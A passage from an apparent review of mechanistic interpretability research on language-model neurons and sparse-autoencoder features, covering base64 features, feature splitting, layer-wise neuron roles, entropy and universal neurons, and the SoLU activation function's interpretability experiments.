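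The correlation between the score and the feature's activation was only 0.38, compared with 0.74 in a similar test of a feature for Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low correlation mostly to the scoring formula, which also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, and those have a feature of their own. The feature also does not activate on single digits, which presumably lowers the correlation further. Bricken and colleagues base their claim that the feature is specific to base64 mainly on random examples from every level of activation.

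They also ablated features and, separately, held them at high values while the model wrote text. They report that the base64 feature affected the predictions as expected. They found a closely matching feature (correlation 0.85) in a second model trained from a different random starting point. Base64 features appeared so reliably that the team began using them to check that an autoencoder was working.

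The neuron that best matched the letter feature, out of 512, had a correlation with it of just 0.18. It responded to base64, but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, and its output weights favoured file-name endings over base64 fragments. Someone who studied only this model's neurons would not have found one specific to base64.

Two models are not enough to establish that SoLU caused the difference, especially since they were trained on different data and the search in the ReLU model started from a feature that covers only part of base64. The comparison does show that a model can respond specifically to base64 without having a neuron for it.

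### Whether the three features are real

In a dictionary of 16,384 features, Bricken and colleagues found many more than three for base64. They call this feature splitting. They conjecture that the model contains many narrow features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary has room for only one broad feature per cluster. The first three base64 features point in similar directions, which is consistent with this conjecture and also reflects the similarity of the tokens they promote.

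Splitting could also come from the autoencoder, whose penalty on the sum of feature activations can favour a split even when the model keeps two properties separate. Suppose the model represents "base64" and "single digit" as perpendicular directions, and their strengths on some token are 3 and 4. An autoencoder with one feature for each property incurs a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. An autoencoder with a single "digit in base64" feature, pointing along the combined vector, can rebuild the same activations with a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A larger dictionary has room for this combined feature, and once it exists, the general base64 feature no longer has to fire on digits.

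*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) uses the base64 features as its example of this problem and argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies. If so, the disappearance of the general feature from a larger dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks a general representation of base64. In a closely related effect called absorption, the general feature remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that stops firing on "Lily" once another feature specialises in that name. The base64 feature that skips digits could be described as either splitting or absorption.

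The digit feature promotes different tokens from the letter feature, and the autoencoder never has access to these effects during training. This is still weak evidence that the model has a dedicated feature for each, because a model with separate representations of "base64" and "single digit" could produce the same pattern by adding their effects, one raising base64 fragments and the other lowering digits. Bricken and colleagues accept that their penalty may favour overly specific features. They still expect some of the specific ones to be real, because a model can make sharper predictions with a dedicated feature than by adding two general effects. For the digit feature, though, adding the two effects seems sufficient to explain which tokens it promotes.

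Another approach is to check whether the number of features levels off as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tried this on networks with 64 hidden neurons and an artificial task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the count levelled off, even in dictionaries 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With a weak penalty it kept rising, which the paper attributes to spurious splitting. But the 7-versus-5 calculation implies that a weaker penalty should reduce the reward for combined features, so the penalty can't be the only cause of splitting. For real text, nobody knows how many base64 features there should be. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) is similarly cautious about an apostrophe feature that split by context, saying that the finer features may reflect the model or may only help the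 autoencoder meet its training objective.

### Neurons that split as models grow

Elhage and colleagues had already noticed something similar in neurons, without using an autoencoder. A neuron in a small SoLU model sometimes seemed to correspond to several more specific neurons in a larger one. For example, one hexadecimal neuron corresponded to neurons for individual characters, such as "3" in hexadecimal text. Another, which responded to tokens that look English but are German in context, corresponded to neurons for particular words, such as the German article "die".

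Neuron splitting closely resembles feature splitting, but it occurs when the language model itself gets bigger, rather than when a bigger dictionary is used on the same model. The narrower units are therefore part of what the model computes and cannot be by-products of a dictionary, which makes it more plausible that some of the narrow base64 features are real too. This evidence is limited because Elhage and colleagues mention only a few cases and did not investigate them in detail. SoLU also discourages neurons from firing together, so it may itself favour one neuron for "3 in hexadecimal" over separate neurons for "3" and "hexadecimal".

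*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes image models that don't use SoLU, versions of an improved InceptionV1 that span a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If language models behave the same way, a neuron for all base64 text may be typical mainly of small models, and a search for one in a large model could fail because several specialised neurons each respond to only some base64 text.

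### Base64 in recent open models

Units with base64 labels also appear in much larger models, although the available examples are autoencoder features in the residual stream, not neurons. Neuronpedia lists one in Google's Gemma 3 27B with the automatic label "Base64 encoded strings". It also lists one in Llama 3.1 8B that, according to its automatic description, fires on long runs of base64 characters, such as the contents of cryptographic key files. The Llama feature is active on about 1 token in 7,700.

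These labels deserve less trust than the description of the 2022 neuron. Neuronpedia gives a feature in Gemma 3 12B two automatic labels, "base64 encoding" and a broader one about long identifiers that mix letters and digits, and lists no example activations to help choose between them. A feature in Gemma 2 27B is also labelled "base64 encoding", but Neuronpedia lists "Sixty", "6", "encoder" and "encoded" among the tokens it promotes most. The feature may well respond to discussion of base64, or to the name itself, rather than to encoded text.

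## What specialised neurons respond to from the first layer to the last

The base64 neuron came from a one-layer model, where a neuron acts directly on the prediction. Deeper models can divide the work between layers. Elhage and colleagues looked through SoLU models with 16 to 64 layers and found that early neurons often joined tokens into words, middle ones often responded to more abstract content, and late ones often turned words back into tokens. They called this picture very preliminary because it rested on selected examples. Later studies have supported parts of it with probes and ablations, but have also found neurons that don't fit it.

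### Early layers: from tokens to words

A tokeniser often splits text into pieces that mean little by themselves. For example, "Trending" can become "Trend" and "ing", and "ing" could end thousands of words. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in an early layer that fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending", which gives later layers a signal for the whole word. They call this de-tokenisation.

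Other early neurons separate different uses of the same token. Three fire on "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans text, and none fires on the English verb. Another group distinguishes uses of "<" by whether it appears in Python code, HTML or IRC chat logs. The character is a less-than sign in Python, opens a tag in HTML and usually comes before a username in a chat log, so what should follow it differs. The only evidence for all these neurons is their top-activating examples.

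A year later, Gurnee and colleagues studied ordinary models with sparse probes, which test how well a few neurons can predict a property of the text. They probed seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and all use GELU, for more than 100 features, including languages, programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people.

One study tested neurons in the early layers on 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their parts. It looked for neurons that fire on the whole phrase but not when either word appears in another pair, and found many that passed this test almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, one that responded to "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven".

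A model can still recognise a phrase by combining several such neurons. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three in the same layer. Each also fires on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. If each neuron fired on an independently chosen 1% of all word pairs, all three would fire on only about one pair in a million.

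Superposition breaks down when too many features are present at once, so it is well suited to phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token pairs, far more than any layer has neurons, but only one pair can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues also worked out that neurons that use superposition should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, a constant that keeps the neuron inactive unless the match is very good. The early layers showed this pattern most strongly in every model, which suggests that roughly the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than the rest. This evidence is indirect, but it agrees with the probe results.

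Early neurons each appeared to respond to one thing in the SoLU models and to several unrelated things in Pythia. The activation function may explain the difference, since Elhage and colleagues easily understood many early neurons in SoLU models but had made almost no progress with those in ordinary models. However, Pythia's compound-word neurons also appeared to have a single meaning until tests on more text revealed others. The SoLU neurons were not tested as broadly, so some may also have had meanings that did not show up in the examples that activated them most.

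### Middle layers: contexts and abstractions

Elhage and colleagues describe a middle-layer neuron that fires on numbers, whether digits or words, only when they count people. It would respond to "twelve" in "twelve passengers" but not in "twelve boxes". Another seems to help the model follow the columns of plain-text tables. The evidence here is again limited to examples.

Gurnee and colleagues provide much stronger evidence for neurons that track the context of a whole passage, such as its language. They had expected contexts to have dedicated neurons for two reasons. A context helps predict nearly every token in a passage, so it may be worth a whole neuron. Several contexts can also apply at once, which makes superposition riskier than it is for phrases. Using probes, they found neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents, among others, mostly in middle layers.

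The probes used activations averaged over whole passages, so the researchers also checked individual tokens. This ruled out the possibility that a supposed French neuron responds only to French nouns, for example. It also showed that context neurons might help the model distinguish between uses of the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code. When the researchers ablated the neurons for French, Go and patents, the damage in each case was largely confined to the matching context.

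Gurnee and colleagues tested these neurons with a probe, a token-level check and an ablation, but say only that the neurons appear to be monosemantic. A neuron may also respond to a different category from the one people have in mind. Many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments, which are part of the file but are notes that programmers write for other people. In the largest model, one neuron fires on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles.

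### What changed with model size

On average, Gurnee and colleagues needed fewer neurons to detect a feature in larger models, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with a few neurons as the models grew. Parts of speech and compound words were about as easy to detect at every size. Some very simple properties of the text took the fewest neurons to detect in the smallest models.

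Gurnee and colleagues think two processes explain most of this. The first is that larger models have room to learn rarer features. A fact about people may get its own neuron only in models above a certain size, while parts of speech are worth learning even in the smallest model. The second is neuron splitting, where a small model might have a single neuron for words in capital letters and a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online text. A one-neuron probe for capital letters would then score worse on the larger model, even though each of these neurons had a more precise meaning.

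A falling score can therefore mean either more mixed neurons or more specific ones. All seven models also belong to one family and were trained on the same data, so other families might show different trends.

### Context neurons in the first layer

Context neurons also occur outside the middle layers of a model. Gibson read neurons' inputs from the weights and found at least 100 context neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. They include neurons for astronomy, religious texts and code, as well as the one that separates Commonwealth from American English.

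The models' design partly explains why Gurnee and colleagues found nothing similar in Pythia's first layer. In Pythia, each layer's attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel, so the first feed-forward layer receives only the current token. In GPT-2, the feed-forward part comes after attention, so it can also use information from the token's context.

Gibson compared his estimates with what the attention heads sent to the neurons on 1,000 random texts, rather than using a probe or an ablation. The median correlation was 0.95. The estimates were less accurate for unusual texts, and for the Bible they were consistently too low. The comparison makes it fairly certain what drives these neurons, but it doesn't test whether the model's predictions depend on them.

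### Neurons for languages

Other researchers start by removing parts of the model to see which ones matter for a language. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 open models and six languages, including English, Thai and Swahili. They call any row or column of a weight matrix a "neuron", so many of their units are not feed-forward neurons. They count a unit as related to a language if removing it consistently changes the model's output on text in that language.

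About 0.3% of the units were related to all six languages, and a similar share were "exclusive" to each language. Switching off either group greatly increased the prediction error, while switching off equally many random units had little effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had selected the units whose removal changes the output, so these were almost bound to matter more than random ones. A better test of specialisation would be whether removing the French units harms French more than German. The label "exclusive" is also too strong, because the formula rules out only units related to all six languages, so a unit related to five would count as exclusive to each of them.

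In recent models such as Qwen2.5, the shared units matter far more than the exclusive ones. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of abstract thought that does not depend on any language, but the shared units could also be necessary for processing any input. In a somewhat more informative experiment, further training of only the exclusive units in Llama-3.1-8B raised its average score on translated school maths problems by 4.0 points, while training the same number of random units lowered it by 0.6.

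Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked models the same questions in two languages and compared which feed-forward neurons were highly active. For example, among questions asked in Chinese, those about life in China had a larger share of Chinese-specific neurons among the highly active neurons than those about life in the United States. This comparison counts activations, so it can't show whether the extra neurons improve the answers.

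### Neurons for narrative

In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (October 2026) reported neurons that are more active on stories than on other text. They used passages rated from 1 to 5 for how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another and how vivid the setting is. They selected every neuron whose average activation correlated with the overall rating at 0.5 or higher. This gave 2,534 neurons in GPT-2 Small (6.9% of the total) and 4,157 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.9%).

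The researchers then set all the selected neurons to zero at once and tested the models on 394 new passages. Prediction error rose more on more story-like passages, with a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-2 Small and 0.65 in both Llama and Gemma-2-2B, compared with about zero for random sets of the same size. Zeroing the neurons also changed what the models wrote. In Llama's output, the rating for the sequence of events fell by 0.78 points, compared with 0.09 for random neurons. Llama still chose the right ending for a short English story about as well as before.

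The selected neurons together clearly matter for narrative text, but no single one necessarily represents narrative. Stories contain more names, past-tense verbs and dialogue than most other writing, so a neuron that responds to any of these could have been selected. Correlations were weaker within a single genre, at 0.10 to 0.21 for fables, although fables also vary less in how story-like they are. The random sets had the same number of neurons as the selected set but weren't matched for layer or activation strength, which may exaggerate the contrast.

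### Late layers: from words back to tokens

Some neurons near the end of the model help turn words back into tokens, reversing the work of the early layers. Elhage and colleagues call this re-tokenisation. It is needed because the model may have selected a whole word but can only output one token at a time. They found a last-layer neuron that fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag", "glers". Another fires on "n" and promotes "app", as needed for "nappies". The evidence includes both examples of text that activates each neuron and the neuron's effect on the logits.

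Many late neurons affect a whole class of tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that raise the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and others that lower them. Some neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the rest.

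Neurons that promote a class of tokens become more common from about halfway through the model, and neurons that suppress a class become much more common at the very end. The pattern was nearly identical in five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting points, and similar in five Pythia models. The evidence for it comes from the neurons' output weights, without probes or ablations.

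Surprisingly, suppression neurons for years are much more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and correct for earlier neurons that have raised its probability too far. Someone who looked only at the text on which such a neuron fires would probably conclude, wrongly, that it raises the probability of a year.

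### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some late neurons hardly favour any token over another. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium with unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. This was odd because training penalises large weights, so they should persist only if they are useful. When the researchers raised the neuron's activation, the ranking of possible next tokens stayed mostly the same, but the probabilities became more even. Such neurons are called entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

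Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how entropy neurons regulate a model's confidence. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions, which makes the residual stream vector longer. The final LayerNorm then scales the whole vector back to a standard size, which shrinks the part that affects the logits.

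Suppose the useful part of the vector has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20, so after LayerNorm the useful part is half as large as it would have been without the neuron. If the logits of three candidate tokens were 4, 2 and 0, they become 2, 1 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 87% to 67%, but it remains the top token.

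To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with the LayerNorm scaling free to change and once with it held fixed. Holding the scaling fixed did not significantly change the effect of the replacement for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. They found the same kind of neuron in models from other families, including Llama 2 7B.

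*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests the role of LayerNorm directly, using versions of GPT-2 retrained to work without it. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three entropy neurons lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%, so an ablation that measured only the loss could easily have missed their effect. In the versions without LayerNorm, ablating the same neurons had almost no effect.

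Stolfo and colleagues also studied when a model uses entropy neurons. They gave GPT-2 Small random passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model becomes very confident during the second copy because it can predict each token from the first. One entropy neuron becomes more active at the same time, and holding its activation at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron therefore limits the model's confidence, which slightly raises the loss when the model is right but avoids a very large loss when it is confidently wrong. Attention heads that detect repetition are at least partly responsible for the neuron's increased activity, since disabling three of them brought its activation close to its level in the first copy.

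Stolfo and colleagues found a related type, token frequency neurons, which move the model's prediction towards or away from how often each token appears in the training data. One in a Pythia model makes predictions less confident by bringing them closer to these frequencies. Surprisingly, it does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, probably because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

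Neurons can also control attention heads. A head must distribute a fixed total of attention, and many heads place most of it on the marker at the start of the text when attending elsewhere would not be useful. In GPT-2 Medium, what a typical head copies from this marker is about 19 times smaller than what it copies from an average token, so a head that attends only to the marker produces very little output. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues identified neurons whose output should make heads attend more to the marker. When they removed one such neuron's contribution to the input of a single head, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

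### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues used 100 million tokens to compare five versions of GPT-2, each trained from a different random starting point. If a neuron's role were an accident of training, the other versions would probably have no equivalent. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They then subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons of a layer, and called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5.

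Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. They are usually inactive and occasionally fire strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. Several groups were concentrated at particular depths in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers:

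| What the neuron responds to | Where it is most common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The current token | First two layers | Fires on one letter, and less strongly on tokens that begin with it |
| Position in the text | First three layers | Activation depends on how far into the text the token is |
| The previous token | Fifth to seventh layers | Fires when the previous token contains a comma |
| Grammar | No particular depth | Fires on negation, plurals or a verb form |

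Researchers also found many neurons for topics, such as medicine or places in Canada. They identified all these groups by comparing activations with several hundred automatically generated labels, a method closer to probing than to ablation.

Universal neurons are not necessarily monosemantic. Many have near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 neurons that fire on the marker at the start of the text. These duplicates may share their most frequent meaning but differ in their rarer ones. More than 1.3% of neurons could be interpretable, since two models could learn the same content but divide it differently between their neurons.

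*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the predictions, perhaps partly because every later layer depends on the first.

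## The softmax linear unit and its test against ordinary models

The neurons for base64 text and for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans come from models that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic designed to be easier to interpret. They suspected that superposition made ordinary models hard to interpret, so they chose to train models with less of it. They guessed that this would be easier than separating the mixed features after training, which is what sparse autoencoders later did. They also pointed out that the people who try to understand a language model are often the people who design it, who can therefore pick a design that is easier to understand.

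### From GELU to SoLU

The fraction by which GELU multiplies each pre-activation is close to a sigmoid:

GELU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x), where sigmoid(z) = e^z / (e^z + 1)

At x = 2, for example, the approximation gives 1.94 and the exact function 1.95. The 1 in the denominator is e⁰, so the sigmoid in effect weighs the neuron's pre-activation against a fixed alternative of zero. The softmax function does the same kind of weighing among many numbers at once. It raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total. Elhage and colleagues put it in place of the sigmoid and called the result the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. In a layer with pre-activations x₁ to xₙ, the activation of neuron i is

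xᵢ · e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + … + e^xₙ)

or, for the whole layer, SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x). The fractions add up to 1, so one neuron's share can grow only if the others' shares shrink. With ReLU or GELU, a neuron's activation depends on its own pre-activation and nothing else. With SoLU, it depends on every neuron in the layer.

Three small examples from the SoLU paper show the effect, here with GELU for comparison:

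| Pre-activations | After GELU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the input (4, 1, 4, 1), the large values are four times the small ones. GELU raises this ratio to just under five, and SoLU raises it to 80, leaving the small values close to zero. SoLU also roughly halves the two large values, because the softmax weights sum to one and they share nearly all of it. A neuron that is active alone, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps 95% of its value, while four equally active neurons keep a quarter each.

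This favours putting a feature on a single neuron. Suppose a feature has strength 4. If one neuron carries it, the pre-activations are (4, 0, 0, 0). If four neurons share it equally, they are (2, 2, 2, 2), which is a vector of the same length. After GELU the two vectors have lengths 4.0 and 3.9, so the choice hardly matters. After SoLU the lengths are 3.8 and 1.0.

Real layers are much wider, which makes the difference larger. In a layer of 3,072 neurons where every inactive neuron has a pre-activation of zero, each inactive neuron adds e⁰ = 1 to the denominator, so a single active neuron needs a pre-activation of about 8 to keep half its value. A feature of strength 8 on one neuron produces an output of length 3.9, about 30 times the 0.13 produced when four neurons share the same feature equally.

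Elhage and colleagues had listed properties that might reduce polysemanticity, and SoLU has three of them. The competition between neurons is a form of lateral inhibition, the neuroscience term for active cells damping the activity of their neighbours. It leads to approximate sparsity, in which only a few neurons have activations far from zero on any given token. The sparsity is approximate because the softmax never gives a neuron a fraction of exactly zero, whereas ReLU often outputs exactly zero.

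SoLU also grows faster than linearly. Ignoring the shared denominator, a neuron's output is x · eˣ, which is 2.7 at x = 1 and 14.8 at x = 2. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, explain why this should discourage mixed neurons. Suppose French text and legal language each raise the same neuron's pre-activation by 1. Either one alone gives an output of 2.7, but a French contract gives 14.8, far more than the 5.4 that two separate neurons would give in total. With ReLU, the output would be 1 for either feature and 2 for both, the same total as two separate neurons. The SoLU neuron therefore overreacts when both features are present. This never happens if the features never occur together, which is the case superposition favours.

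### Performance with and without LayerNorm

In early experiments, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable but reduced the models' performance to that of ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues thought it would be hard to persuade companies to accept this loss, even for a dramatic gain in interpretability, because making up for it would require training a larger model, and the largest models already cost millions of dollars to train in 2022.

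The superposition hypothesis predicts a penalty like this, because a model that can't share neurons between features has to give up some features. But SoLU also makes the outputs of a wide layer very small unless one neuron dominates, which could hamper training for reasons unrelated to superposition.

The team tried to correct the scale by adding a LayerNorm straight after SoLU, so that the full function became

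f(x) = LayerNorm(x · softmax(x))

Adding a LayerNorm after the softmax linear unit restored the lost performance. The researchers later came to believe that, besides fixing the scale, it also let back in some features that are spread over many neurons, as small activations. They interpret the activations before this LayerNorm.

They then compared this version with ordinary models at sizes from one layer to 64, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, with each size roughly four times the last. The two models at each size shared all their training settings, which the team had not tuned for SoLU. To make small differences visible, they converted each difference in loss into a multiplier on model size. A SoLU model with one billion parameters that matched the loss of an ordinary model with two billion would have a multiplier of 2. The measured multipliers all fell between 0.95 and 1.05,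 and the one at 50 billion parameters was 1.01. In most cases the difference in loss was no more than about 0.01 nats, out of a total loss of 1.6 to 3, and is more likely than not to be noise. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

Scores on seven benchmarks were also similar overall. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic, while ordinary models seemed better at TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A shortage of shared neurons would plausibly hurt factual recall first, because there are many facts and each is rarely needed. However, one benchmark is not enough evidence to establish this.

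Loss and benchmark scores measure only a model's final output. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared the internal layers of SoLU and GELU models. They used small three- and four-layer models that Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind SoLU, had trained with each activation function. Their method, model stitching, passes the residual stream from one model's early layers through a linear layer into another model's later layers. Only the linear layer is trained. If the early layers produce information that the later layers can use, the combined model should still predict text well.

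Brown and colleagues found that joining early SoLU layers to late GELU layers gave a higher loss than joining early GELU layers to late SoLU layers, at every layer they tried. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the layers' capacity, so a GELU model's internal vectors may contain more information useful for prediction. If so, SoLU has a drawback that the matching benchmark scores don't show.

They also stitched each model to an identical copy of itself as a baseline, in which case the linear layer ideally learns to change nothing. SoLU models did better than GELU models here too, which suggests that they are easier to stitch and makes the main result harder to interpret. Late SoLU layers might work better with vectors from any model, in which case part of the asymmetry would not depend on what the early layers contain. Difficulty in training the linear layer can't be the whole explanation,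 though, since both mixed combinations also did worse than GELU joined to GELU. The larger of the two model sizes has 13 million parameters, while Anthropic's largest SoLU model has almost 4,000 times as many. Brown and colleagues say that the result may not carry over to much larger models.

### The rating experiment

To test whether SoLU neurons were easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues randomly selected 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes: 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They added 60 from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660. Because these neurons were chosen at random, they can be used to estimate how common interpretable neurons are, unlike the base64 neuron and the paper's other examples.

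Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each one came from. For each neuron, the rater typically saw 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, that made the neuron fire strongly. Shades of red showed how active the neuron was on each token. The rater had one to two minutes to find a theme, and the neuron passed if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase relating to music.

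In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons passed. Each percentage is based on 240 neurons, so the 25-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points either way and is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the 64-layer models, 33% of ordinary neurons and 42% of SoLU neurons passed.

The control model's share, around 47%, was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models of its size. The extra LayerNorm may therefore account for some of the improvement by itself, but 60 neurons are too few to tell how much. The margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the control model's true share could be close to that of either the ordinary model or the SoLU model.

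The three raters differed mainly on ordinary neurons. Two of them passed about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons, while the third passed about 20% and 60%. When they discussed this afterwards, the third rater seemed to have applied a stricter standard, particularly in being less willing to ignore weak activations. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU's advantage may be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, but they are reluctant to rely on this.

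A stricter standard lowered the score of ordinary neurons but, oddly, not that of SoLU neurons. One likely reason is that SoLU shrinks weak activations before raters see them. An ordinary neuron that fires strongly on music and weakly on several other things has pale highlights throughout its passages, and a strict rater will fail it. If SoLU pushes the same weak firings close to zero, the highlights disappear and the neuron passes. The third rater's larger gap could therefore partly reflect SoLU's effect on the display. The cleaner highlights also raise a small doubt about the blinding, since a researcher who had spent months with these models might have recognised a SoLU neuron by them.

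The experiment covers one transformer design trained on one dataset. The models resemble GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, but have a longer context of 8,192 tokens, a different way of encoding position and a larger proportion of books in their training data. Elhage and colleagues could not rule out that SoLU helps only in combination with some of these choices, or that other choices would make neurons interpretable without it.

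### The smaller gain at 64 layers

The gain from SoLU was still strong at 12 billion parameters but fell to 9 points at 50 billion. This result is the most worrying for using SoLU in practice, because the largest models are the ones people most need to understand.

In a sample of 60 neurons, 42% is 25 neurons and 33% is 20. A difference of five neurons is consistent with no gain, and just about consistent with the 25-point gain at smaller sizes. The fall in the SoLU share from about 60% to 42% is harder to attribute to chance, so something probably did change. The experiment is not enough to determine how much of the benefit was lost.

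Elhage and colleagues offer two explanations and don't claim to know which is right. Larger models may have neurons for more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in a minute or two. The neurons would then be as interpretable as before but take longer to interpret. The researchers had the impression that the 64-layer model's neurons did respond to more sophisticated concepts. Alternatively, something about very deep models or their training may weaken the effect of SoLU.

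The first explanation, that concepts become harder to recognise as models grow, doesn't easily explain why the share of ordinary neurons that passed stayed at about a third. It could still be right if those neurons are mostly simple ones, such as neurons for a single word, which are easy to recognise in a model of any size, while SoLU's extra neurons grow more abstract. Giving raters half an hour with each of the 64-layer neurons would help to settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

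The larger models also differ from the small ones in how they compute the softmax and the LayerNorm. A whole layer's activations would not fit on one processor, so the team split both operations into blocks. A neuron in such a model competes only with others in its block, so a feature spread over several blocks avoids some of the competition. In informal experiments, the splitting had no substantial effect on performance or interpretability, so it probably does not explain why the results differ with model size.

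### Why the team lost confidence in the measure

Elhage and colleagues used their ratings to measure whether a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation to someone who looks at it briefly, and never presented them as proof that a neuron has one meaning. With longer investigation, some neurons that passed would have failed, and some that failed would have turned out to follow a simple rule. Raters also saw few near misses, because they were shown only passages in which the neuron fired. Cammarata and other researchers had earlier confirmed curve detectors in an image model using seven kinds of evidence in two papers, but nobody could do that much work for each of 660 neurons.

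Top-activating examples show only whether a neuron has a single meaning when it fires strongly. The researchers expected that neurons with one meaning at high activations would tend to have one meaning at all activations. In a note added after publication, they say they have become more pessimistic, because further experiments made this look less likely, at least when someone sets out to make the strong activations monosemantic. They conclude that this quick measure is probably not a good guide for people who want to design monosemantic models.

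When two models have the same activation function, the number of neurons with clean top examples might be a fair indication of which has more monosemantic neurons. But SoLU enlarges strong activations relative to weak ones, which directly changes the activations used in the measure. It could therefore raise the score without giving neurons fewer meanings. The 25-point gain is good evidence that SoLU makes the strong firings of more neurons understandable, but weak evidence about the rest of what those neurons do.

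Some later papers overstate the result. Foote and colleagues, for instance, write that SoLU models have been shown to contain more neurons that represent a single feature, but the experiment showed only that more neurons appear to do so after a minute or two of inspection.

The ratings still have some value, and they match the researchers' experience that SoLU models were much easier to explore. They are useful for finding places to start, even if the neurons have other meanings at lower activations, but much less useful for ruling out that a neuron is doing anything else. Elhage and colleagues also warn that having a readable list of neurons would not mean understanding the model. GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and someone would still have to work out how they work together.

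### SoLU after 2022

SoLU's later use has mostly been in small research models. Nanda released versions with one to four layers, alongside GELU versions for comparison, so that people outside the large companies could practise on them. One of these, *SoLU 1L512W C4 Code*, still had about 23,000 downloads in a single month, although such counts can include automated downloads. Foote and colleagues built their graphs of neuron behaviour for another small SoLU model, which has six layers of 3,072 neurons each. A review, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), treats the reliance on SoLU as a limitation of those graphs, because SoLU models are uncommon.

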